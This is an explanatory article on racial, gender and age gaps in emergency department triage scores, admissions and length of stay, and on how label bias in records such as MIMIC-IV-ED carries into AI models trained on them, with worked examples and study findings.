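# Demographic bias in emergency department triage and admission records, and in the AI trained on them

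## How an emergency visit becomes training data

An emergency department treats patients in order of urgency, so within minutes of each arrival somebody has to judge whether the patient can safely wait. This judgement is called triage. In the United States, where people made more than 143 million emergency visits in 2018, a nurse usually makes it using the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Hospitals record the score, whether the patient was admitted or sent home, and how long the visit lasted. Developers train AI models on the records of many thousands of past visits to predict what the staff would have recorded for a new patient.

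Researchers have found that the recorded values differ by race, gender and age among patients whose records are otherwise similar. These differences might reflect how urgently the patients needed care. They might also come from the people who recorded the values. The cause can't be determined from the record alone, because each entry is something a patient reported, a device measured or a staff member decided, and none is a direct measure of need.

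### One visit, from the door to the ward

A hypothetical patient, a 58-year-old Black woman, walks into an emergency department at 9:10 a.m. with pressure in her chest. Her record begins with the time, how she arrived, and her self-reported gender and race.

A triage nurse asks a patient what brought her in and types her answer, "chest pain", into a free-text field as the chief complaint. The nurse then measures a heart rate of 104 beats a minute, 18 breaths a minute, an oxygen saturation of 97 percent and a blood pressure of 148/90. The patient rates her pain at 6 out of 10. The nurse has to choose a triage level based on this information and how the patient looks. *Emergency Department Triage*, from the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP), describes triage as primarily nurse-led, though the arrangement varies. *Early Rooming Triage* describes departments that station a physician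 or another practitioner at triage, and others that send patients straight to a room, where the triage team has even less information.

The nurse works through four questions in a fixed order. They are decision points A to D in the *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) from the Emergency Nurses Association (ENA), which owns the scale.

At decision point A, the nurse asks whether the patient needs an immediate life-saving intervention, such as help with breathing, emergency drugs or blood. If so, the nurse assigns level 1. A patient with chest pain, a systolic blood pressure (the upper figure) of 80 and signs of failing circulation would qualify. The invented patient is much less ill than this and does not qualify.

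At B, the nurse asks whether the patient is at high risk of getting worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress. A yes to any of these means level 2. ENA's examples include "active chest pain, suspicious for acute coronary syndrome", which is a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. Nurses following the algorithm in good faith can disagree about what is "suspicious". One who thinks of a heart attack will choose level 2, while one who thinks of a pulled muscle will go on to C. A pain rating of 7 or more requires the nurse only to consider level 2, and the current version calls for clinical observation to corroborate what the patient reports, so a nurse who doubts the patient can discount the rating. An electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, may help if staff take one within ten minutes, since an abnormal tracing means level 2. The invented patient's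 ECG is normal, which does not rule out a heart attack. Her nurse suspects a strained muscle and goes on to C.

At C, the nurse estimates how many different types of resource the patient will use before a physician can decide where she goes next. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5. Laboratory tests count as one resource however many the physician orders. X-rays and intravenous fluids count separately, while oral drugs, splints and the physical examination do not count. Because the nurse is forecasting what colleagues will do, partly from memory of similar patients, levels 3 to 5 reflect expected treatment as well as the nurse's view of the patient's condition. The nurse expects the invented patient to need blood tests and a chest x-ray, which are two types of resource, and so assigns level 3.

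D is a check on vital signs that can move a patient back up to level 2. For adults, the danger zone begins at a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92 percent. In the previous version of the scale, set out in ESI Triage Research Team's *Appendix B. ESI Triage Algorithm, v. 4* (2004), the nurse made this check only for patients who needed two or more resources, and only had to "consider" level 2 if a reading was in the danger zone. The fifth version extends the check to everyone not already at level 1 or 2, but the nurse still decides whether to move the patient up. In one of ENA's worked examples, a woman of 34 with abdominal pain and a heart rate of 102 stays at level 3 because her other readings are normal. In another, a woman of 72 with chronic lung disease and an infected cat bite has a heart rate of 105 and fast breathing, and moves up to level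 2. The invented patient's heart rate of 104 could justify level 2 or level 3. Her nurse puts it down to nerves and leaves her at level 3.

So the nurse's judgement entered twice, both times at the boundary between levels 2 and 3, and the record contains only the final number. That boundary matters most because researchers often reduce the scale to two categories, counting levels 1 and 2 as high acuity. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals in northern California. Nurses there gave level 1 to 33,491 visits, level 2 to 929,555 and level 3 to 3,262,047. Nearly all high-acuity scores were therefore 2s, and a patient who narrowly misses one gets a 3. Sax and colleagues call the scale subjective at the same two points where the nurse's judgement entered, the high-risk situation and the count of resources.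 Research that ENA cites found that nurses were about 43 percent accurate at decision point B.

Crowding can also affect the score. Version 4 defined a high-risk patient as one "you would put in your last open bed". ENA dropped this language in version 5 because triage nurses in crowded departments had been basing scores on the space available. ENA also warns of colleagues who press the nurse to downgrade a patient when the department is full.

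The invented patient goes back to the waiting room. When a physician sees her, a blood test shows a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and at one o'clock the physician decides to admit her. She waits for a bed until 4:25 that afternoon. Her triage score remains 3. The score describes the first encounter, so ENA tells staff not to change it once a physician or advanced practice provider has seen the patient. Some time after she leaves the department, coders who never met her enter her diagnoses for billing.

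### What version 5 changed, and when

The emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) in 1998. The Emergency Nurses Association (ENA) took it over in 2019 and published version 5 in 2023, adding a passage on bias and stigma. In that passage, ENA warns that racial, age and gender bias can lead nurses to ignore critical cues, and asks them to look for such bias in themselves. ENA also concedes in the preface that some practice cases in its previous handbook reinforced bias, particularly about sepsis and anxiety.

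Most of the data researchers have studied are older than the new passage. The California visits date from 2016 to 2020, under version 4, and the Boston visits described below date from 2011 to 2019. Gaps in those records therefore can't show whether the passage works. The passage remains the current guidance, and ENA's *List of updates to ESI Handbook* (2025) records corrections to the same edition as late as September 2025.

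### The visit as a row of data

A developer sees the woman's visit only as a row in a table. The entries a model receives as input are called features, and the entry it has to predict is called the label.

| Entry | Invented value | Who sets it, and when | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race | 58, female, Black | Patient, on arrival | Feature (developers may leave race out) |
| Arrival | 9:10, walked in | Staff, on arrival | Feature |
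| Chief complaint | "chest pain" | Nurse, at triage | Feature |
| Vital signs, pain | Heart rate 104, pain 6, and so on | Nurse and patient, at triage | Feature |
| Triage score | 3 | Nurse, at triage | Label, or feature for later predictions |
| Admission | Yes | Physician, after tests | Label |
| Length of stay | 435 minutes | Arrival and departure times | Label |
| Diagnosis codes | Heart attack | Billing coders, after the visit | Too late for a tool used during the visit |

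Each label suits a different tool. A model trained on triage scores suggests a score for a new patient, which the nurse can use as a first draft or a second opinion. *MIMIC-IV-Ext Triage Instruction Corpus* (2025) provides 9,629 triage cases, aligned with the ESI, for training language models to do this. Commercial software already calculates such scores. ENA (2023) describes a study that compared ratings from KATE, Mednition's AI platform, with nurses' ratings for more than 9,600 records of patients with heart failure or heart attacks. A model trained on admissions estimates early in the visit whether the patient will need a hospital bed, so that staff can start looking for one. Such a model often uses the triage score as an input, in which case the nurse's score of 3 counts as evidence that the woman can go home. A model trained on length of stay predicts how long she will occupy a space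 in the department.

The last of these labels is the hardest to interpret. The woman's 435 minutes include almost four hours before the decision to admit her and almost three and a half waiting for a bed, which have different causes. Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay*, could not separate the two in their data. They counted a stay as long if it exceeded the median, which was 390 minutes for admitted patients and 300 for those sent home, so hers counts as long.

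### The Boston records

Their data came from *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), a dataset used throughout this field. It contains the records of about 425,000 emergency stays between 2011 and 2019 at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. Any researcher who completes a short training course and signs a data use agreement can work with them. *Multimodal Clinical Monitoring in the Emergency Department*, which introduces a newer dataset, describes MIMIC-IV-ED as the only public emergency care dataset before it. Other work builds on MIMIC-IV-ED, such as *MIMICEL* (2023), which rearranges its tables into a log of the steps in each visit.

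The database has six tables. One records arrivals and departures, along with gender, race and the outcome of the visit. The others hold the triage assessment, later vital signs, the patient's usual medicines, the drugs dispensed during the stay and the billing diagnoses. Age comes from a linked hospital database. Insurance status and primary language also come from there, but only for admitted patients, so researchers cannot use those two fields to explain who was admitted.

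Three features of the data limit what researchers can conclude from them. First, to protect privacy, Johnson and colleagues shifted each patient's dates by a different random amount, so researchers cannot tell which patients were in the department at the same time or how crowded it was when a nurse chose a score. Second, some entries are missing. The triage score is absent from 6,987 rows and the temperature from 23,415, and Coggan and colleagues had to drop 8.3 percent of visits for missing or incomplete information. They note that very sick patients may bypass triage altogether, so the visits with missing data are unlikely to be a random sample. Third, scoring varies by hospital. According to MIMIC's *The triage table*, the Boston hospital lists stroke among the conditions that trigger level 1, whereas ENA puts signs of stroke at level 2 unless the patient needs a life-saving intervention.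 A score of 1 in Boston therefore means something slightly different from a 1 elsewhere, and a model trained on one hospital's scores learns that hospital's scoring practices.

### Measuring a gap, and measuring a model

Most studies of these records express a gap as an odds ratio. The odds of admission are the number of visits that ended in admission divided by the number that did not. Coggan and colleagues give these counts for the Boston hospital:

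| | Admitted | Not admitted | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 23,319 | 63,329 | 0.37 |
| White patients | 94,154 | 132,126 | 0.71 |

Dividing 0.37 by 0.71 gives an odds ratio of about 0.52, where 1 would mean no gap. Black patients' visits ended in admission 27 percent of the time and White patients' visits 42 percent of the time, so Black patients' visits were 65 percent as likely to end in admission, not 52 percent. When an outcome is common, the odds ratio is further from 1 than the ratio of the percentages.

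These raw counts compare patients with very different conditions, such as sprained ankles and heart attacks. To compare similar visits, Coggan and colleagues used propensity-score matching. They estimated each visit's propensity score, which is the probability that the patient was Black rather than White, given variables such as chief complaint and vital signs. They then paired visits by Black patients with visits by White patients that had nearly the same score, and left out visits without a close match. This makes the two groups similar, on average, on the variables used. The odds ratio is the number of pairs in which the hospital admitted only the Black patient, divided by the number in which it admitted only the White patient. For example, 740 pairs of the first kind and 1,000 of the second would give an odds ratio of 0.74.

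That is the adjusted odds ratio they report for admission, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.73 to 0.76. Matching can make groups alike only on the variables it uses. The paper's list of adjustment variables does not include age, yet 61 percent of visits by patients in their eighties ended in admission, against 13 percent of visits by those under 30. If the Black patients were younger on average, age could explain some of the remaining gap in admissions.

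Models are usually evaluated by their AUC, short for "area under the curve". For a model that predicts admission, this is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen visit that ended in admission higher than a randomly chosen visit that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For a model that predicts triage, the same calculation compares visits with and without a high-acuity score. Both calculations treat the recorded label as correct, whatever the patient needed. The invented woman was given a 3, which doesn't count as high-acuity, so ranking her high would lower a triage model's AUC even if the model did so because it detected signs of a heart attack.

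## When a gap between groups is an error in the label

If nurses undertriage one group of patients more often than another, giving them less urgent scores than they need, the recorded scores are wrong more often for that group. Researchers call this label bias. It is one of several possible causes of a gap between groups.

### The definition

Label bias exists when patients with the same need have different chances of getting a given label, depending on their group. Write Y = 1 for a patient who needs urgent care and Y = 0 for one who does not, S = 1 for a high-acuity score, and G for the patient's group. Triage scores are biased between groups W and B if

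P(S = 1 | Y, G = W) ≠ P(S = 1 | Y, G = B)

for Y = 1, for Y = 0, or for both. In practice this means comparing two rates: how often patients who need urgent care get a high-acuity score, and how often everyone else gets one.

*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar definition, in which the chance that a true label gets changed depends only on that label and the group. This assumption keeps the mathematics simple, but it is unlikely to hold at triage, where a nurse has more room for doubt over chest pain than over a broken wrist. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) counts only one kind of error, a positive label changed to a negative one in the disadvantaged group. At triage, that would include the undertriage of group B but leave out the overtriage of group W, which can produce the same gap.

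### One record, two explanations

In a hypothetical example, groups W and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 300 need urgent care. In group W, nurses give a high-acuity score to 80 percent of the patients who need urgent care and 15 percent of those who don't, for a total of 240 + 105 = 345 patients. In group B, the percentages are 70 and 10, for a total of 210 + 70 = 280. The recorded high-acuity rates are therefore 34.5 percent for group W and 28.0 percent for group B, and the odds ratio for B relative to W is about 0.74. This gap is label bias because the groups have the same need but nurses score group B lower.

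Now suppose that only 200 patients in group B need urgent care, and that in both groups nurses give high-acuity scores to 80 percent of patients who need urgent care and 15 percent of those who don't. Group B then has 160 + 120 = 280 high-acuity scores. The recorded rates and the odds ratio are the same as before, but there is no label bias.

| | Patients needing urgent care | High-acuity scores among them | High-acuity scores among the rest | Recorded rate |
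|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group W | 300 | 240 (80%) | 105 (15%) | 34.5% |
| Group B, biased scores | 300 | 210 (70%) | 70 (10%) | 28.0% |
| Group B, lower need | 200 | 160 (80%) | 120 (15%) | 28.0% |

The record can't separate the two cases because each recorded rate depends on three unknowns. If a share p of a group needs urgent care, and nurses give high-acuity scores to a share s of those patients and a share f of the rest, the recorded rate is ps + (1 − p)f. Group B's 28.0 percent could also come from a mix of lower need and label bias, for example if 250 patients needed urgent care and the rates were 76 and 12 percent. The absence of a gap doesn't prove that the scores are fair either. If 400 patients in group B needed urgent care and nurses scored the group at the lower rates of 70 and 10 percent, its recorded rate would be 34.0 percent, almost the same as group W's.

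The right response depends on which explanation is true. To close the gap, nurses would have to give 65 more patients in group B a high-acuity score. If the cause is label bias, nurses have undertriaged 90 patients in that group, and all 65 new scores could go to those patients. If the cause is lower need, nurses have undertriaged only 40, so at least 25 of the new scores would go to patients who did not need them.

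Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, describe the same problem with diagnoses. Without further assumptions, nobody can tell a rare condition from an underreported one. Their method can recover how much more common a condition is in one group than in another, though not how common it is in either. It assumes that doctors never record the condition in someone who does not have it, that every true case within a group has the same chance of being diagnosed, and that patients with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition whatever their group. Triage scores violate the first assumption, since nurses give high-acuity scores to many patients who turn out not to need them.

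### Random error, missing records and intent

Nurses make mistakes with every group. In the lower-need case above, they undertriage 20 percent of urgent patients and overtriage 15 percent of the rest, in both groups. Equal error rates shrink a real gap between groups but do not create one. The groups differ by 10 percentage points in need but by only 6.5 in the record, and the odds ratio is 0.58 for need and 0.74 for the score. Epidemiologists call equal error non-differential misclassification. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* describes the same bias towards "no effect" when researchers misrecord what people were exposed to.

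Missing records can produce a gap even if nurses treat both groups alike. Suppose that need is equal and 345 patients in each group warrant a high-acuity score by the nurses' usual standards, but staff rush 90 of group B's 345 past triage without recording one. That leaves 255 high-acuity scores among the 910 patients with scores, which is 28.0 percent again. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, shows that some very sick patients in the Boston records lacked scores in this way. Only 2.1 percent of stays by people aged 80 and over and 1.5 percent of stays at ages 18 to 64 lacked a score, but 63 and 42 percent of those unscored stays, respectively, ended in death or early intensive care. Missing scores on that scale could move the rate in this example by little more than one percentage point.

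Patients who leave before a physician sees them may have a triage score but no admission decision. Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026) excluded such visits from *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*. If one group waits longer and so leaves more often, excluding these patients changes who is compared. Counting them as "not admitted" is no better, because it wrongly labels a missing decision as a decision not to admit.

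Under this definition, label bias also doesn't depend on motive. Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026), in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, point to pulse oximeters, whose oxygen readings have been less accurate in some racial groups because of differences in skin. If an oximeter shows 93 percent for a Black patient whose true saturation is 90 percent, her reading falls outside the ESI's danger zone. A nurse who follows every rule may then give her a less urgent score than a White patient in the same condition, which is label bias without intentional discrimination. Discrimination can also occur without label bias, as when a prejudiced nurse gives a patient a score that is not urgent enough and a colleague corrects it before it enters the record.

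### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

The best-known case of label bias comes from outside the emergency department. US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for care management programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm was meant to predict health needs, but its developers chose the patient's total medical costs in the following year as the label. They did not give it race as an input.

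The algorithm worked as a predictor of costs. Black and White patients with the same risk score later had similar costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). But costs are a biased record of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues found that care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less when the specific illnesses were also the same. They suggest poorer access to care, less trust in the health system and different treatment from doctors as possible reasons.

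Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of risk, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the program, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

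To test whether the label was responsible for the bias, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, 21.0 percent when it predicted avoidable costs, and 26.7 percent when it predicted active chronic illnesses. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined costs with health, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 percent.

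Emergency records are harder to check. Obermeyer and colleagues could show the bias because they had diagnoses and laboratory results to compare with the costs. In an emergency record, staff decisions shape most of the other possible measures of need, including which tests a patient gets. The manufacturer also had a better label in its own data, but triage has no ready replacement for the nurse's score.

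### From a biased label to a biased model

The argument that models trained on emergency records repeat this failure has four premises:

1. Staff record patients with equal need differently, depending on their group.
2. Hospitals read a model's prediction of the record as a statement of need.
3. The trained model therefore scores equally ill patients differently.
4. Controlling for chief complaint and diagnosis does not cure this.

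A sceptic of the claim about staff could reply that group B may have needed urgent care less often, as in the lower-need case above. Testing that reply requires evidence about need that doesn't come from the score. The gap's position on the scale is one clue. *Racial/Ethnic differences in emergency department triage assignment among visits for substance use* reports that the biggest Black–White differences fell between levels 2, 3 and 4, where the nurse's judgement matters most. Label bias would produce this pattern, but those three levels also hold 94 percent of stays in the Boston records, so almost any gap in those records would appear there.

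Whether it is a mistake to read the prediction as need depends on the tool. A bed manager uses an admission model to estimate how many patients physicians will admit, biased decisions included, so the record is the right target. The makers of the cost algorithm had a similar defence, since the programs existed partly to save money. The defence fails for a tool that suggests triage scores, because the scores determine which patients wait.

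Ordinary accuracy checks will not expose the mistake, because a model can predict the label equally well in both groups even when the label means something different in each. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this performance-invariant bias. Human review may not help much either. Doctors had a say in who joined the care management program, but 19.2 percent of the patients enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random from each band of risk scores.

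The "therefore" in the third premise depends on the unstated assumption that the model can tell the groups apart. In the earlier case with biased scores, among patients who have an even chance of needing urgent care, nurses give a high-acuity score to 47.5 percent in group W (halfway between 80 and 15) and 40 percent in group B. A model can learn both figures if its inputs include the group or allow it to be inferred. Otherwise, it learns the average, which is 43.75 percent if the groups are equally large, and predicts that for all of these patients.

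*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports an experiment on medical images that supports this. The researchers relabelled 25 percent of the true cases in one group as healthy and tested the models on correct labels. Where the groups were hard to tell apart, accuracy for the mislabelled group mostly recovered, because the models learned from the other group's correct labels. Its accuracy fell further where the groups were easier to tell apart. The wrong labels were a small share of all labels, so the recovery might be weaker where errors are common.

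Many medical inputs, however, reveal something about a patient's group. Ceccon and colleagues introduced errors into the training labels of seven datasets and found that label bias combined with proxies for group membership could do far more harm than having too few examples from the disadvantaged group. The cost algorithm was biased even though race was not one of its inputs.

Controlling for complaint and diagnosis can help researchers measure label bias. If patients with the same complaint and vital signs are equally likely to need urgent care in both groups, any gap that remains is label bias. But the comparison doesn't correct the labels, so a model with the complaint among its inputs can still learn 47.5 percent for one group and 40 percent for the other. If staff also record complaints or reach diagnoses differently by group, the complaint or diagnosis is a mediator, and controlling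 for it hides part of the bias.

Extra inputs can make a model worse at finding patients who need care. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict costs on the synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. One had 150 inputs, including demographics and past costs, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic illnesses, whatever the size of the program, and it selected more Black patients. They also prove that more inputs generally help when the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise.

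### Hard cases

Older patients get higher scores, and for good reason. In Nguyen's study, nurses gave a high-acuity score in 56 percent of stays by people aged 80 and over and in 33 percent at ages 18 to 64. The older patients were also about three times as likely to die in the hospital or enter intensive care within 24 hours. Among patients who had either outcome, nurses gave high-acuity scores to 88.9 percent of the older group and 86.0 percent of the younger group. Among patients who had neither, the figures were 51.2 and 31.0 percent. If these outcomes are the measure of need, the scores favor older patients. But of two patients who stay out of intensive care, an 85-year-old may still need a doctor sooner than a 30-year-old, so the measure is too coarse to establish whether the scores are biased.

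The reverse comparison, of outcomes at the same triage score, makes older patients look neglected. At level 3, they had the critical outcome 3.5 times as often as the younger patients' rate would predict. Nguyen's two findings are compatible, because a group that is sicker overall will tend to be sicker at each score, even if nurses treat everyone alike. The invented lower-need case shows the same effect without any label bias, since 70 percent of group W's high-acuity patients need urgent care, compared with 57 percent of group B's. A difference in need at a fixed score therefore does not by itself establish label bias. The cost study's figures of 4.8 and 3.8 illnesses also compare need at a fixed score, so the $1,801 difference at equal illness matters more to the argument.

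Under the definition, a label can be biased even when nurses treat men and women with the same complaint alike. Suppose that 80 of every 100 men having a heart attack report chest pain, but only 60 of every 100 women do, and that the rest report nausea. Nurses give a high-acuity score to 90 percent of patients with chest pain and 30 percent of patients with nausea, regardless of gender. Then 78 of the men and 66 of the women get a high-acuity score. A study that matched these patients on complaint would find no gap, but the label is still biased because the women needed care just as urgently. It may be unfair to blame a nurse for what nobody could have known at triage, but a model trained on these scores will still rank the women too low.

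The case also violates the assumption that the same symptoms carry the same risk in both groups. If equal numbers of men and women arrive with nausea, a woman is twice as likely as a man to be having a heart attack. The final diagnosis may not correct the error. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), on predicting acute coronary syndrome from ECGs, discusses outcomes known only for the patients someone chose to test. If physicians test fewer women with nausea, some heart attacks never enter the record, and the record understates how many women the nurses undertriaged. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated a group whose diagnoses came late. A model trained without correction predicted too few cases in that group, with 1.34 observed for every one predicted.

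Labels can be biased even if every score in the disadvantaged group is correct. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients in each group need urgent care and nurses give all of them a high-acuity score, but also give one to 65 patients in group W who do not need it. The recorded high-acuity rates are 36.5 percent in group W and 30.0 percent in group B, an odds ratio of about 0.75 for group B relative to group W. Patients in group B then wait behind 65 people who should not be ahead of them.

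Forcing the two groups to match would make a classifier miss positives in the group whose labels are correct. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives an example in which one group's labels are all correct and 70 percent of the other group's true negatives are recorded as positives. Without constraints, a classifier could find every positive in the correctly labelled group. When developers require it to find equal shares of the recorded positives in both groups, it finds only half of them in that group.

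In real records, even deciding who was overtriaged is difficult. Hoffmann and colleagues studied 74,564 visits by children with behavioral health symptoms and classified 57 percent as overtriaged and 8 percent as undertriaged. They counted a level 2 score as overtriage if the child had stable vital signs, a pain rating below 7, normal alertness and no emergency drugs. But the ESI handbook tells nurses to give level 2 to a child who is a danger to themselves or others. A nurse who followed the handbook and gave level 2 to a suicidal teenager who met the study's conditions would therefore be counted as overtriaging.

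## Recorded gaps in triage scores, admission and length of stay

Coggan and colleagues found gaps in all three labels in the Boston hospital's records. They analyzed 389,835 visits by 190,578 adults, and 35 percent of the visits ended in admission. The size of each gap depends on which visits they treated as alike, and they used more variables to decide this for admission and length of stay than for the triage score.

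To compare triage scores, the researchers matched visits on what the triage nurse could have known: the chief complaint, the pain rating, how and when the patient arrived, the calendar period, any visits in the previous 30 days, and four vital signs (temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure). To compare admissions, they also matched on the triage score, vital signs taken later in the visit, and the Charlson score, which summarizes a patient's serious illnesses from the diagnosis codes. They could add insurance, marital status and primary language only when comparing the lengths of stay of admitted patients.

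The table gives their adjusted odds ratios. Italics mark ratios that were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Group | Compared with | High-acuity score | Admission | Long stay before admission | Long stay before discharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.14 | *0.99* |
| Hispanic | White | 0.79 | 0.68 | *1.06* | *1.02* |
| Asian | White | 0.89 | 0.87 | *1.03* | *0.94* |
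| American Indian | White | *1.15* | *1.07* | *0.88* | *1.21* |
| Native Hawaiian | White | *1.02* | *0.81* | *0.50* | *1.07* |
| Other race | White | 0.87 | 0.82 | *1.03* | *1.03* |
| Men | Women | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Age 30–39 | 18–29 | 1.24 | 1.34 | *1.13* | 1.33 |
| Age 40–49 | 18–29 | 1.37 | 1.76 | 1.19 | 1.67 |
| Age 50–59 | 18–29 | 1.58 | 2.30 | *1.12* | 1.76 |
| Age 60–69 | 18–29 | 1.86 | 2.97 | *1.10* | 1.89 |
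| Age 70–79 | 18–29 | 2.08 | 3.56 | *1.15* | 2.13 |
| Age 80–89 | 18–29 | 2.15 | 4.27 | *1.14* | 2.35 |
| Age 90 and over | 18–29 | 2.11 | 4.24 | *1.31* | 2.29 |

Nurses gave a high-acuity score in 37 percent of all visits. If that was the rate among the matched White patients, an odds ratio of 0.76 means the rate among the matched Black patients was about 31 percent, or six fewer in every hundred. The ratio for American Indian patients comes from only 949 visits, but its confidence interval, from 0.94 to 1.40, rules out a gap as large as the one for Black patients.

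The intervals for the larger groups are very narrow (0.75 to 0.78 for Black patients' triage scores), and probably too narrow, because the average patient came twice and the calculation treats every pair of visits as independent. Even so, the design is a much bigger concern than sampling error. All the visits were to one hospital before 2020, and the matching left out age and oxygen saturation.

### Triage scores at other hospitals

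Records from another hospital give some idea of how much age matters. Peitzman, Carreras Tartak and colleagues (2023), in *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints*, studied 297,355 adult visits to an urban teaching hospital where Black patients were on average eight years younger than White patients. Nurses there did not yet use the ESI as a formal protocol and instead followed the hospital's own guidelines to send each patient to a low-, middle- or high-acuity area. They sent 11.7 percent of Black patients and 19.0 percent of White patients to the high-acuity area, a raw odds ratio of 0.56. Adjusting for age, gender, arrival by ambulance and the outcome of the visit brought the ratio to 0.76, so these variables accounted for about half of the gap. The exact match with the Boston figure is a coincidence, because this study measured where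 patients were sent rather than their triage scores, but the gap that remained after adjustment makes age less likely to explain the whole of the Boston gap.

Insurance doesn't seem to explain the gap either. *Investigating racial disparities within an emergency department rapid-triage system* (2022) compares 5,151 visits by Black patients with 7,179 by White patients at a hospital in St. Paul, Minnesota, matched by sex, age band, insurance type, complaint and approximate time of day. Nurses put 59.8 percent of the Black patients and 67.0 percent of the White patients at levels 1 to 3, an odds ratio of 0.73. Most of these scores were 3s, so the gap lies mainly between levels 3 and 4, which nurses choose between by estimating how many resources a patient will use.

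Patel, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Patient sex, racial and ethnic disparities in emergency department triage*, also adjusted for age and insurance. They examined 186,840 visits to an academic, a city and a rural hospital in the southeastern United States, and found differences by race and sex at all three. The differences did not change significantly with wait times in the department, which is evidence against crowding being the main cause.

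The US Veterans Affairs (VA) health system is open to all eligible veterans on the same terms, which removes some differences in access to care. Vigil, Alcock and colleagues (2015), in *Ethnic Disparities in Emergency Severity Index Scores*, analyzed 359,642 visits to 22 VA emergency departments. They left out level 1, where nurses have little discretion, and adjusted for age, heart rate, breathing rate, pain and substance-use diagnoses. Black men's scores were 0.08 of a level less urgent than White men's. A gap of that size would arise if nurses scored 8 in every 100 Black men one level less urgent than similar White men and the other 92 the same. Among women, the difference was 0.03. These gaps are small, and differences in why people came could account for some of them, since the main model did not adjust for chief complaint.

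Vigil and colleagues also found that differences between nurses accounted for 21 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 13 percent for patients' characteristics. A nurse's age, gender and experience did not predict the scores. The statistical model had no term for the hospital, so part of the 21 percent may come from local scoring habits. In either case, an AI model trained on these scores learns from labels that depend partly on which nurse assigned them.

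The findings for Asian patients conflict. Coggan and colleagues found fewer high-acuity scores, while Peitzman and colleagues found slightly more placements in the high-acuity area (1.06). A sizeable raw difference at the VA disappeared after adjustment.

### Complaints that nurses have to take on trust

If nurses' judgement produces the gap, it should be widest where they have little other information. Peitzman and colleagues tested this by grouping complaints according to the evidence for them. Chest pain, breathlessness and other pain depend on the patient's account, fever and low blood pressure on a measurement, and confusion on what someone other than the patient observed. For stroke alerts and heart attacks visible on an ECG, a protocol sends every patient to the high-acuity area.

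| Complaint | Black against White patients (95 percent interval) | Visits |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 0.77 (0.67–0.88) | 16,171 |
| Breathlessness | 0.79 (0.68–0.92) | 13,150 |
| Any pain | 0.83 (0.75–0.92) | 73,486 |
| Fever | 1.08 (0.85–1.37) | 4,108 |
| Low blood pressure | 0.99 (0.70–1.41) | 6,331 |
| Confusion | 1.06 (0.44–2.54) | 638 |

The pattern fits the prediction, but only fever contrasts clearly with chest pain, because the intervals for low blood pressure and confusion are wide enough to include the chest pain ratio of 0.77. There is also contrary evidence on fever. *Racial Disparities in Triage Acuity and Time to Provider in Adult Patients* (2026), a conference abstract on 854 adults with fever at one hospital, reports that Black patients' odds of getting level 2 instead of level 3 were 0.6 times those of White patients, after adjustment for temperature, oxygen saturation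 and blood pressure. Its interval, 0.4 to 0.9, overlaps slightly with the earlier one.

Later records from the hospital that supplied the Boston data provide better support. Carreras Tartak, Grossestreuer and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language*, studied 93,728 visits there between July 2021 and June 2023. Staff could summon a team by calling a "trigger", which requires an abnormal vital sign or another listed criterion. They could also call a "priority assessment", for which a colleague's concern is enough. Among patients of the same age, sex and ESI level, the odds ratio for Black against White patients was 0.88 for triggers and 0.72 for priority assessments, so the gap was wider where staff had more discretion. The researchers did not adjust for complaint, so differences in the conditions patients came in with could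 explain the smaller gap and part of the larger one.

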